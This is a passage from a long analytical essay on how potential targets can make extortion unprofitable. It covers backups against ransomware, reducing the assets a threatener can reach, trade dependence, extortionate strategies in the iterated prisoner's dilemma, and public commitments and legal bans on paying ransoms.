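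The researchers then narrowed the comparison to people who live in the same town today and whose ancestors lived within 150 kilometres of the new eastern border, on either side. The descendants of the expelled were still better educated. They also placed less value on material goods, owned fewer physical assets than they could afford, and had higher hopes for their children's education. Becker and colleagues found no sign that better schools or jobs explained the difference, and concluded that losing everything had changed what these families wanted to own.

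People therefore do move their wealth into forms that nobody can confiscate, and the habit can last for generations. But the Polish case doesn't show whether this protects them from extortion, because the Soviet authorities wanted the land and didn't offer to leave the Poles alone in return for payment. Education kept its value through the expulsion because people could take it with them, but it wouldn't have stopped anyone from threatening them or their children.

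### Wealth that moves too easily

An owner of cryptocurrency can send a fortune to a stranger within minutes, and no bank can delay or reverse the payment. This makes rich owners attractive targets for kidnappers. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency. They cut off one of his fingers and demanded a cryptocurrency ransom from another co-founder before the police freed him.

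Ledger's devices protect the owner's secret keys from hackers, but a kidnapper can force someone to use the device. Bob could reduce his ability to pay a kidnapper by keeping $300 in an ordinary wallet and the rest in one that needs two other people's approval or releases money only after a week's delay.

Alice has to know about this arrangement, or she may hurt Bob for money he can't give her. Even then, the other person who can approve a payment might receive a demand while someone holds Bob, as in the Balland case, where the kidnappers held one man and sent their demand to another. A long delay is safer in this respect because nobody can waive it. The best protection is for strangers not to know that Bob has the money.

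### Reducing the harm

A target can also make the threatened harm less serious. Friedman describes in *The Hostage Problem* how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's son William as security for a promise. When John broke the promise and Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could father more. Stephen had overestimated how much John valued William, or at least how much John would admit to valuing him, and he couldn't bring himself to carry out the threat.

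Some of the things people care about can be copied, though most can't be replaced. Suppose all Bob's wealth is in business records, and good copies would cut his possible loss from $10,000 to $1,000. By Baumann's conditions, Alice must then demand more than the $500 it costs her to press the threat and less than half the harm, which is now also $500, so no demand can work. In general, a target can rule out every workable demand by cutting the possible harm to twice what it costs the threatener to press the threat.

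Backups also make up for the weakness of holding knowledge. If Bob has $300 in cash and has written down enough to recover 90% of his knowledge, he would lose $1,270 in all if Alice pressed the button. His r2 rises from 0.03 to 0.31. He has less to give Alice and less reason to pay, since he should pay $300 only if he thinks she is more than 24% likely to press.

A backup leaves the target's goals unchanged, while a surrogate goal would add a new one to divert threats from the others. Backups also protect against fires, floods and broken disks, which justifies part of the expense.

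### A model of ransomware and backups

Ransomware is a good test of whether backups help, because attackers threaten data that the victim could have copied. Cedarbaum, Shortland and Patja (2026), introducing Shortland's history of ransomware, *Dark Screens*, put the cost of ransomware to the world economy at $75 billion a year.

*On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models the choice between backing up and paying. Each firm chooses a backup effort, b, which is mainly how often it copies its data. A firm that copies twice as often loses half as much work, so the loss from a ransomware attack is L/b, where L is the loss at an effort of 1. The attacker chooses how hard to attack and what ransom, r, to demand.

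An attacked firm suffers some interruption to its business whether it pays or not, so this doesn't affect its decision. It pays only if

r ≤ L/b.

Backups also limit the damage from ordinary accidents, which is F/b when a firm puts effort b into backing up. If each unit of effort costs C, a firm that considers only accidents minimises C × b + βF/b, where β is the weight it gives to future losses. It therefore chooses b = √(βF/C), so firms back up less when backups are more expensive.

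In the simulations there are 100 firms, L and F are both 5, the interruption costs 10, and β is 0.9. An attacker who makes an effort a infects a share a/(10 + a) of the firms. Each unit of effort costs him 10, and the software costs another 10. His profit is

100r × a/(10 + a) − 10a − 10.

He does best with a = 10(√r − 1), which gives him a profit of 100(√r − 1)² − 10. This is positive only if r is above about 1.73. Since victims pay at most 5/b, an effort of 2.9 by every firm is enough to keep him away. The formulas give these results for firms that think only of accidents:

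| Cost of a unit of backup effort | Effort each firm chooses | Most it would pay | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 | None, so he doesn't attack |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 58 |

When backups are cheap, firms put enough effort into them to deter the attacker, even without meaning to. At a cost of 0.8, their effort is slightly too low to do so, and each firm has a 31% chance of an attack that costs it about 12. If every firm raised its effort to 2.9, there would be no attacks, and the net cost to each would be only about 0.08 because it would also lose less from accidents.

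Firms don't do this because one firm's backups have almost no effect on how hard the attacker tries. A firm facing a ransom too high to be worth paying would raise its backup effort to about 2.7. But if every firm did so, the attacker would ask for less, paying would become cheaper than backing up, and firms would cut their effort again. This is the free-riding problem of coalitions, even though each firm's backups protect only its own data.

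In simulations by Laszka and colleagues, attackers stay away when a unit of backup effort costs less than 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, firms would do best if they all backed up enough to deter attackers, but they back up too little. Above 1, deterrence is no longer worth its cost, though firms would still gain by agreeing to back up more. The shortfall persists however much weight firms give to the future, so procrastination alone doesn't explain it.

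They also simulated two groups of firms, such as hospitals and universities. When one group's data became more valuable, that group did worse and the other did better, because the attacker focused on those with more to lose. The shift is strongest when attackers choose their victims, for instance by writing emails to trick particular employees. Bob's backups may therefore protect him partly by making Carol a more attractive target, and he may be at greater risk if her backups are better than his.

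### How far backups can go in practice

The units in this model are arbitrary. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (Galinkin, 2021) used real prices and reached a less encouraging result. It estimated that an attack cost $4,200 to mount, that 54% of attacks locked data, and that 56% of those victims paid. Average payments were between about $170,000 and $312,000. At the lower average, the share of locked-out victims who pay would have to fall below 4,200/(0.54 × 170,404), or 4.6%, before the attacks lost money. At the higher average, it would have to fall below 2.5%.

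The gain ratio helps little in such cases, because withholding a key costs an attacker almost nothing. The relevant cost is that of mounting the attack, which was tiny compared with the ransoms. Galinkin still considers off-site backups, with government incentives to adopt them, the most promising remedy, and notes that attackers would probably find other work before their profits reached zero. Backups would also reduce the amounts victims will pay, which the calculation treats as fixed.

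Nobody knows very precisely how often ransomware victims pay. Laszka and colleagues cite an IBM survey in which 70% of executives at attacked firms reported a payment, and another survey from the same period in which 96% of victims had not paid. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a Sophos survey in which about 56% of organisations whose data attackers locked in 2024 got it back by paying. Security companies ran many of these surveys, which may have reached very different kinds of victim.

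In Zhang and colleagues' model of the haggling that follows an attack, the attacker can get no more than the data is worth to the victim, and no more than the victim can pay. Backups lower the first limit, and holding little cash lowers the second. Some attackers look up a victim's finances before deciding how much to demand.

The model also includes losses that grow while the business is closed, so a complete backup may not be enough. Suppose Bob's shop loses $200 for every day it is closed, and restoring his data would take ten days from his copies but one day with the attacker's key. The key would save him $1,800, so he might pay up to that amount for data he already has. A target should practise restoring everything and time it.

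The copies must also survive the attack. If they are on the same network as the originals, the attacker can lock both. Keeping one copy disconnected prevents this, but that copy is harder to update.

Fang, Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Should the Ransomware be Paid?*, warn that backups can cost more than the losses they prevent. But their model also includes attackers who take the ransom and never return the files, and they suspect that such attackers are more common than people expect. A victim who can restore her own data doesn't have to guess whether the attacker would return it if she paid.

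### When the threat is to publish

A backup protects Bob from losing his data, but not from Alice's threat to publish her own copy. Laszka and colleagues noted in 2017 that backups can't deter this kind of attack, and many ransomware groups have since adopted it. Some lock the data and also threaten to release it, while others have stopped locking it and only threaten to release it.

*Out of the Crypt* (Unit 42, 2026) reports that attackers locked data in 78% of the extortion cases Unit 42 saw in 2025, down from around 90% or more in each of the previous four years. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, and it sees only some victims. Other companies report the same trend but very different levels. Google's figure for data theft and extortion rose from about 2% of incidents in 2020 to 15% in 2025. Resilience's figure for extortion without locking data rose from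 49% in the first half of 2025 to 65% in the second.

Unit 42 names four causes for the change in attackers' methods: better backups, software that interrupts attacks, how fast attackers can now copy data, and laws that make a leak expensive for the victim. It doesn't separate their effects, so the figures are consistent with the idea that backups drove the change but don't prove it. Locking data also remained by far the more common method in Unit 42's own cases, which suggests that many victims still couldn't restore their data quickly.

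Rules that require firms to report a theft within days protect customers, but they also give the attacker a deadline to exploit. Fines and lawsuits add to the harm he can threaten. By 2026 some groups had found other ways to frighten victims. One flooded victims' websites with traffic and passed stolen material to journalists. Another made false emergency calls that sent armed police to employees' homes.

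The best preparation for a threat to publish records is to hold fewer of them, because nobody can leak records that a firm has deleted or never collected. The firm can encrypt the records it has to keep, so that a thief can't read them, and divide them among separate systems, so that one break-in doesn't expose everything. Paying an attacker not to publish is a poor substitute for these measures, because the victim can't check that the attacker has destroyed his copies, and he can repeat the threat later. Paying for a working decryption key, by contrast, at least gets the victim's files back.

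### The cost of having little to take

Money is useful to threateners for the same reasons it is useful to its owner. If Bob keeps only $300 in cash to avoid being threatened, he can't rent Alice's pump for $1,000 when the flood comes, and he loses $10,000 worth of goods. A merchant short of cash also misses bargains every month because he can't buy stock at short notice, while extortion may happen once in a lifetime or not at all.

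He will also find it harder to defend himself in other ways, because he needs money to build a counterthreat, support a coalition or compensate a fellow member who has suffered an attack. Knowledge such as a locksmith's or a lawyer's is valuable to any group of potential targets, but it can replace only some of that money.

Whole societies may have lost out in a similar way. In University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar calls good land for tubers "a curse of plenty", because it prevented the emergence of states and held back economic development. Nobody could tax this food, so it couldn't fund roads or irrigation.

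How much Bob gives up depends on how much of his wealth he ties up. He can keep enough cash for a month's business and put the rest into assets that take time to turn into cash, such as a house or a long-term deposit. His wealth still earns something and he can still borrow against it. But any delay that hinders Alice will also hinder him in an emergency, and if a bank will lend him money against his house within the hour, Alice can demand that he borrow it.

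## Becoming a valued partner

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann suggests that Bob be cooperative towards others in general, so that anyone who threatens him gives up the chance to trade with him later. This can conflict with keeping his wealth out of a threatener's reach, which makes him a less attractive target but can also make people less interested in trading with him.

### What the lost trade is worth

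Suppose Alice earns an extra $100 a month by selling goods to Bob. If he stops buying from her, she loses $100 next month, $100 the month after, and so on. Money counts for less the later it comes. Economists call the value today of a dollar next month the discount factor, d. If the trade brings Alice v a month, losing it from next month on costs her

dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d).

Say Alice is certain that Bob would pay her $1,000 and then never deal with her again. If d is 0.9, the lost trade is worth $90/0.1 = $900, so the threat leaves her $100 ahead. If d is 0.95, the lost trade is worth $95/0.05 = $1,900, and the threat leaves her $900 worse off. The threat loses her money once d passes about 0.91.

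The discount factor also depends on how likely the trade is to continue. If Alice values next month's dollar at 95 cents but thinks there is a one-in-ten chance each month that Bob will leave town, d is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and the trade is worth only $590 to her. If both know that their last trade will be in December, by November she has only $95 to lose.

Bob's protection depends on how much more Alice earns from him than she could earn without him. If she could sell the same goods to Carol for a profit of $60 a month, losing Bob would cost her only $40 a month. Even at a discount factor of 0.95, that loss has a present value of $760, so the threat is profitable again. Bob therefore needs to be hard to replace, not just pleasant to deal with.

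Alice may lose other customers too. Baumann notes that a threat shows everyone who hears of it that the threatener is willing to be uncooperative. If two more customers like Bob left her, her loss at a discount factor of 0.9 would rise from $900 to $2,700. But a reputation for ruthlessness can be useful, as it is for mafia members and school bullies. Baumann expects the effect on reputation to hurt most threateners, though he thinks this is far from clear.

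### When the trade ends

Bob could stop trading as soon as Alice threatens him, or only if she presses her button. The table shows how sure of payment she needs to be in each case. It assumes that she demands $1,000, that pressing costs her $500, and that she always presses if he refuses.

| Value of the trade to Alice | Trade ends only if she presses | Trade ends as soon as she threatens |
|---|---|---|
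| $0 | 33% | 33% |
| $900 | 58% | 93% |
| $1,900 | 71% | The threat never pays |

Bob can deter Alice more by promising to end their trade at her first threat, because she would then lose it even if he paid. But he would have to keep his word after she made the threat. The trade would also end if she pressed the button, because Bob would be ruined and couldn't buy anything. That protects him less, but Alice has no reason to doubt it, since it doesn't depend on any decision of his.

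She can also demand more. If she is sure Bob will pay, any demand above $1,900 is worth making, even if she loses all her future trade with him. So trade, like a moderate counterthreat, mainly protects him from small demands.

### Would the target really stop trading?

Bob also benefits from the trade. If it is worth $100 a month to him too, ending it for good costs him $1,900 at a discount factor of 0.95, on top of anything he has already paid. Alice may therefore expect him to resume trading within weeks.

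Game theorists call a policy of withdrawing cooperation after an offence a trigger strategy. In the harshest version, cooperation never resumes, while in milder ones it resumes after a time. Bob can choose the shortest break that would cost Alice more than she hoped to gain. At a discount factor of 0.95, a 15-month break costs her about $1,020, just over the $1,000 she hoped to get. It costs Bob the same amount, and it is easier to believe he would accept that loss than the $1,900 loss from a permanent break.

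He also would lose less by leaving than it seems, because someone who has threatened him once may do so again. If he expects Alice to demand $1,000 every year, or about $83 a month, the trade nets him only $17 a month. Giving it up for good then costs him about $320.

### Dependence as leverage

The main objection to this preparation is that trade gives Alice something new to threaten Bob with. If Bob has built his business around her, as the owner of the printing press did around the publisher, she can ruin it without a button by refusing to supply him.

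Suppose the trade is worth $1,900 to Alice and $9,500 to Bob, and she demands $3,000 to keep supplying him. Her gain ratio is 3,000/1,900, or 1.6. His refusal ratio is 3,000/6,500, or 0.46, and the harm ratio is 5, so the threat meets all of Baumann's conditions. If the trade were worth $1,900 to each of them, no demand would work, because she would have to ask for more than $1,900 but less than $950.

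The next table compares this threat with the button. It assumes that pressing the button ends the trade as well.

| Trade is worth to Alice | Trade is worth to Bob | Workable demands with the button | Workable demands by threatening to stop trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $500 to $5,000 | None |
| $1,900 | $1,900 | $2,400 to $5,950 | None |
| $1,900 | $9,500 | $2,400 to $9,750 | $1,900 to $4,750 |
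| $9,500 | $1,900 | None | None |

If Alice and Bob value their trade equally, it rules out small demands. If Alice needs the trade much more than Bob does, she has no workable demand. If Bob needs it much more, she can also threaten to stop trading, and the most she can demand with her original threat rises. As a rule of thumb, Bob becomes exposed to a threat to stop trading once the relationship is worth more than twice as much to him as to her.

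In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman similarly argued that a country gains power over another if it can cut off trade that the other would struggle to replace. One of his main cases was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade was with Germany, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Germany often paid more than world prices for the region's crops, which made it harder for the exporters to sell elsewhere. A potential target should therefore be wary of terms so good that nobody else could match them.

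A country with many trading partners can still depend on one network, and if it loses access to a payment network, it may be unable to pay any of them. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that global economic networks concentrate power in a few central points, and that states controlling those points can gather information from the network or shut adversaries out. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. One of Farrell and Newman's cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, which in 2012 cut off Iranian banks that were under European Union sanctions.

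President Trump's threat of tariffs over Greenland in January 2026 also relied on dependence. He threatened eight European countries even though they were among America's closest partners. The tariffs would have been no threat if those countries' firms had sold nothing to the United States. But American buyers would have paid part of the cost, so the dependence was mutual, which may have helped soften his threats.

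The total value of trade is a poor guide to who depends on whom. China's power over American factories in 2025 came from a few materials that the factories couldn't easily buy elsewhere. Bob should work out how long he could manage without each of his suppliers.

### "Extortion" in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Bob may also worry that being cooperative makes him look easy to exploit. Researchers have studied this with the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. Over many rounds, the players can sustain cooperation because each can punish the other's defections.

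In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), Press and Dyson found strategies that give one player a larger share of the gains from cooperation. They called these strategies extortionate, but in their sense of the word nobody makes an explicit threat, and Bob can end up better off than if the two had never cooperated.

The extortioner first chooses a factor, such as 3. Her average score above the 1 point for mutual defection will then be three times Bob's, however he plays. To enforce this, Alice only has to remember the previous round:

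| Previous round | Chance that Alice cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 85% |
| Alice cooperated, Bob defected | 50% |
| Alice defected, Bob cooperated | 27% |
| Both defected | 0% |

Bob earns the most by cooperating every time. He then averages 1.91 points a round and Alice averages 3.73. If he always defects, both soon fall to 1 point a round, so his cooperation gains him 0.91 points and her 2.73. A higher extortion factor would give Bob less reason to cooperate, which limits how much Alice can demand. Remembering more of the earlier rounds doesn't help Bob escape the extortion.

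If Bob thinks Alice might change her strategy, he can withhold cooperation until she offers a fairer share. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. But if Alice has fixed her strategy, Bob's resistance only hurts them both.

### What people do against extortioners

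In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The students didn't know what they were playing against. Half faced an extortionate program and half a generous one. The generous program always cooperated after its partner cooperated, sometimes cooperated after its partner defected, and was designed never to earn more than its partner. Whichever program they faced, students could expect to earn the most by cooperating in every round.

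The students cooperated 67.7% of the time with the generous programs but only 34.2% with the extortionate ones. The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, as the theory predicts. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones because their partners cooperated much more often.

Students lost money by refusing to cooperate. Against the more extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10% less earned 1.1 cents less a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all, compared with one student in 30 facing a generous program. This is some evidence that Bob would stop trading with Alice even at his own expense, although the students gave up only cents.

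Their resistance seems to depend on whom they think they are resisting. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying whether they were told they were playing a computer and whether they played 60 or 500 rounds. When students knew and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points and the generous one 2.26. When they knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs tied. When they didn't know, the generous program scored higher at either length. People may see little point in teaching a machine to be fair, and they need time to learn that giving in earns them more points.

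Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had people play each other for 49 rounds. Without a bonus, nine players met the criteria for a generous strategy and none of the others seemed to extort. When a player could win €10 by finishing at least 10% ahead, some extorted their partners and continued even when the partners resisted. They earned less from the game itself than the generous players had, so extortion paid only because of the bonus.

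Afterwards, the players rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players averaged 2.0, and extortioners averaged 5.1 in the version where only one player could win the bonus. There were only nine generous players and eight extortioners, but the difference supports Baumann's argument, since an extortioner has to find someone willing to deal with her next time.

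Outside the laboratory, the bonus might be a promotion or an election victory. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment in which people voted for representatives who pushed other groups into contributing more to a shared target. A negotiator who needs votes may therefore threaten a valued partner even if her own side loses trade as a result.

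### What happens when one side can leave

*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) describes another experiment, which tested the balance of dependence directly. One player played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two partners. In one version, this player could replace a partner once every ten rounds with someone who was waiting. The partners couldn't replace anybody, and anyone left out earned nothing.

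Fewer than half of the players who could replace their partners became extortioners (13 of 29), but only one of the 17 who couldn't replace them did. The 13 earned 27.1 cents per interaction, while their partners earned 16.1. In groups without an extortioner, both sides earned 22.1. The few partners who resisted were usually replaced soon afterwards, and by the end many of them seemed to regret resisting. People who might have punished an equal for being unfair gave in to someone who could replace them.

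How much a player can extort also depends on what partners can see of his past behaviour. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) reports on a related game in which only one side could gain by exploiting the other, and players met a new partner every round. When partners saw only what the stronger player had done in the previous round, none of the stronger players earned more than full cooperation would have given them. When partners saw his whole record, 34% of the stronger players did so if they chose round by round, and 59% did if they chose a strategy in advance. A player who cooperates three times in four is still worth cooperating with, and a visible record lets him show that he cooperates at least that often. Bob should therefore look at how a partner has divided the gains with others, as well as whether she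 keeps her word.

Not everyone thinks people resist exploitation well. In *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness*, Pulcu (2024) reanalysed the offers that 50 people made to computer opponents in an ultimatum game, and concluded that these people failed to escape exploitation by the selfish opponent. But he had to convert the ultimatum game into a prisoner's dilemma and project the results far into the future, so this is weaker evidence than watching people play the prisoner's dilemma.

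### Generous in trade, firm against threats

A generous player can still resist extortion. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes "unbending" strategies, some of them generous, against which an extortioner earns less the more she demands.

Suppose Bob plays the more generous of the two generous strategies from the 2014 experiment. He always cooperates in the round after Alice cooperates. If she defects while he cooperates, he cooperates in the next round only 18% of the time, and if both defect, 36% of the time. If she plays her extortionate strategy with a factor of 3, she averages 2.5 points and he averages 1.5. With a factor of 10, she averages only 2.4. If she settles for equal shares, they each average 3, so she does best by being fair.

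While Bob holds firm, he scores less than the 1.91 points he would average by giving in to an extortion factor of 3. Holding firm is worthwhile if Alice notices that her greed is lowering her own score and can change. If she never will, Bob is better off finding someone else to deal with.

In trade, a potential target can treat a hard bargain differently from a threat. If Alice raises her prices, Bob can haggle or buy less. If she threatens to harm him, he stops dealing with her for a period he announced beforehand, then starts again with small orders. Announcing the rule helps her see the break as a response to her threat rather than the start of a feud. The rule also complements a reputation for never paying. He should check that she really made the threat, since a false report from a competitor could ruin a good relationship.

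Bob also has to decide how many suppliers to use. If he buys from five, the other four can fill most of the gap if Alice stops supplying him, so threatening to stop gives her little leverage. But she then earns perhaps $20 a month from him instead of $100. At a discount factor of 0.95, she would lose only $380 in future earnings by using her button, down from $1,900.

If the worst Alice could do is stop supplying Bob, he should use several suppliers. If she could harm him in other ways, he may do better to give her most of his business and keep a small account with Carol that he could expand quickly. Alice then has a lot to lose, and Bob can manage without her. Relying on a single supplier also gives outsiders a way to threaten him. In the kind of extortion Ramírez and colleagues describe, a stranger could demand money from Bob and threaten to pay Alice to stop supplying him if he refuses.

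Trade doesn't deter a stranger who never expected to trade with Bob, such as a kidnapper or a ransomware gang. It may still help Bob indirectly, because everyone who profits from his business has a reason to help him keep it.

Generosity can also shift the balance of dependence. Suppose the trade is worth $100 a month to each of them, and Bob agrees to pay Alice $25 a month more than he has to. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, the relationship is now worth $2,375 to her and $1,425 to him, so she would lose more than he would if it ended. The extra payments cost him $475 in present value, so they are worthwhile only if they reduce his expected losses from her threats by more than that.

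## Committing in advance to refuse

Even a stranger whom trade can't deter can expect to profit from threatening Bob only if the chance that Bob gives in is above the break-even probability. Bob can lower that chance by committing to refuse before anyone threatens him.

### Why giving in costs more than the demand

Paying Alice $1,000 could cost Bob $5,000 in all, if it attracts the four further demands considered earlier. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann suggests that this may be why many people feel strongly that they shouldn't give in to extortion. A reputation for making ordinary bargains doesn't do this damage, because it attracts people who want to trade.

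Several people might also threaten Bob at once. If ten people each demanded $1,000, paying them all would leave him with nothing. Baumann tentatively concludes that such "threat auctions" don't work very well, because refusing everyone looks better as the number of threateners grows.

Refusing is still hard once a threat has arrived. If Alice is sure to press her button, refusing costs Bob $9,000 more than paying, and it benefits him only if it discourages somebody else. The economist Reinhard Selten studied a similar problem in 1978, using a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the rival gets 1. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market, and each gets 2, or start a price war, and both get nothing.

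In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market. The 19th rival can work this out, so it has nothing to fear either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain shares every market and earns 40. But if it could convince the first 17 rivals that it would fight, it would earn 91. Even if ten of them tested it and it fought them all, it would earn 41. Selten accepted the backward reasoning as logically correct, but defended deterrence as reasonable for people who don't decide by logic alone.

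David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed a way to resolve this paradox in 1982. If the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, even an ordinary chain has a reason to fight early on, because sharing the market once would reveal that it doesn't enjoy them. Someone who expects many threats can likewise gain by refusing the first few at a loss, provided later threateners hear about it. This strategy suits a government or a large firm better than it suits Bob, because one threat carried out would ruin him.

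### Threateners build reputations too

The same logic helps Alice if she has several targets. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models a threatener who meets a series of targets one at a time. Carrying out a threat costs her money, but each target thinks there is a small chance that she is the type who always carries out her threats.

Suppose every target has $10,000, Alice's button costs her $500 each time, and the targets start out 1% sure that she is this type. The formulas in the model then give these results:

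| Targets left, including this one | Most that this target will pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | $100 |
| 2 | $2,000 |
| 3 or more | $10,000 |

The last target knows that an ordinary Alice won't press, so he pays only for the 1% risk that she is ruthless. If the second-last target refuses and she presses, the last target raises his estimate of that risk to 5% and pays $500, which equals what pressing cost her. An ordinary Alice is therefore willing to press some of the time, which brings the second-last target's total risk of being pressed to 20%. With three targets left, pressing costs her $500 and protects $2,100 in later payments, so even an ordinary Alice is certain to press.

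In Kreps and Wilson's model, a small doubt helps the chain only if the series is long enough. Dal Bó and colleagues find that two targets are enough when a threatener can collect money. Their model also supports Ian Ayres's side of a legal dispute about corrupt judges. Ayres had argued that a judge who takes bribes has reason to be too harsh on defendants who don't pay, so that later defendants pay more, and that those who didn't pay should get new trials. Judge Richard Posner doubted that a corrupt judge would be harsher on them.

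Targets who never pay weaken Alice's reputation for everyone. If half of them refused no matter what, the second-last target would pay at most $1,000 instead of $2,000, because Alice would gain less by frightening the last one. But the harm falls on those who refuse, some of whom lose everything.

### Pledges and delegates

The simplest commitment is a public promise never to pay. It discourages payment because the target would lose credibility by breaking it. If Bob is certain that Alice would press, he will keep his promise only if losing that credibility would be worse for him than losing $9,000. Baumann notes that everyone has a reason to claim they would refuse, whatever they plan to do. A threatener should therefore believe a promise only to the extent that breaking it would harm the target.

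The American government's promise dates from 1973, when the terrorist group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum. Jenkins (2018) recounts in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* that President Nixon, answering a question at a press conference, said the government would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the terrorists killed two Americans and a Belgian. Nixon's answer then became general policy.

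Governments can break such promises in secret. In the 1980s the Reagan administration sold arms to Iran so that Iran would help free American hostages in Lebanon. Some hostages came home, but the kidnappers seized more people to trade. Secrecy helps a target save face in public, but the extortionist still knows about the payment and may tell others. Suspicion can also harm a target who keeps her word. Jenkins reports that some terrorists have mistaken rescues and escapes for disguised deals.

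He adds that a promise may not deter kidnappers who have never heard of it, or who don't care because they want publicity, a shield against bombing or an excuse to kill. Similarly, Bob's refusal can't deter someone who gains by pressing the button.

A target can also let somebody else decide whether to pay. Schelling pointed out in 1960 that extortionists use thugs and sadists because people expect them to carry out a threat. Bob could similarly leave his money with a trustee who is known to be stubborn and has orders never to pay a ransom. This fails if Bob can dismiss the trustee or if Alice can frighten the trustee.

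Delegation can also make concessions more likely. A government that refuses to make concessions doesn't remove the reward for kidnapping if somebody else will provide it. When guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the American ambassador in 1969, the US government held that Brazil was responsible for his safety, and Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for him. Guerrillas then kidnapped the German and Swiss ambassadors, and Brazil freed 40 prisoners for the first and 70 for the second.

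### Freezing assets and banning ransoms

A target who can't pay doesn't need willpower to refuse. In 1991 Italy adopted a law to freeze the assets of kidnap victims so that their families couldn't raise a ransom. Families can get round a freeze by borrowing from people it doesn't cover, or by hiding the kidnapping from the police. Hiding it is particularly harmful because the police then lose their chance to catch the kidnappers. Jenkins writes that Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransoms for a time, with little apparent effect.

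A ban on paying works like a promise to refuse, with a penalty that the state enforces. If Bob would lose $9,000 more by refusing than by paying, and the authorities discover one secret payment in five, the fine has to be above $45,000 to change his mind. Few prosecutors want to impose such penalties on a frightened family. *Four Myths About Ransoms* reports that an American official threatened to prosecute James Foley's family if they paid a ransom to the Islamic State, which later beheaded him. In 2015 President Obama said that the government would not prosecute families for paying ransoms.

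Firms can also undo a government's policy. Clendenin calls the American policy "toothless" when companies pay with the support of their insurers. Britain has banned insurers from reimbursing ransoms paid to terrorists. In Argentina in the 1970s, the government refused concessions, so guerrillas targeted company executives instead. The guerrillas' demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

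Britain plans to ban ransomware payments by all public bodies, including councils, schools and the health service, and by operators of critical infrastructure. According to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's plans to tackle ransomware*, this would extend an existing ban on payments by government departments. Pinsent Masons explains that other businesses would have to tell the government before paying, and that victims would have to report certain attacks. The government confirmed the plan in July 2025, after a consultation in which nearly three quarters of respondents supported the ban. Goodwin's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* still described the ban as a proposal in February 2026.

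Nobody yet knows whether the ban would deter attackers. Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* calls the idea "untested" and warns about the consequences for infrastructure operators that can no longer pay. Attackers might also switch to private firms, as the Argentine guerrillas did. But many attackers don't choose their victims, and the ban couldn't protect anyone until they noticed that public bodies had stopped paying.

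### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The best statistical evidence for refusing comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016), which estimates how terrorists' success in winning concessions affected the later rate of kidnappings. Between 2001 and 2013, success encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the range was 26% to 57%.

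They compared the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries that reportedly pay, including France, Germany and Canada. The last two groups overlap. The share of cases that ended in concessions was as follows:

| Hostages' country | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
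| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Even the countries with a reputation for paying made concessions in fewer than a quarter of cases, and kidnappers of Americans still won concessions in about one in ten. Some of those concessions came from other governments. The figures therefore compare a high rate of refusal with a higher one. Concessions also may not have caused all of the increase, because a terrorist group that is growing stronger may both win more concessions and take more hostages.

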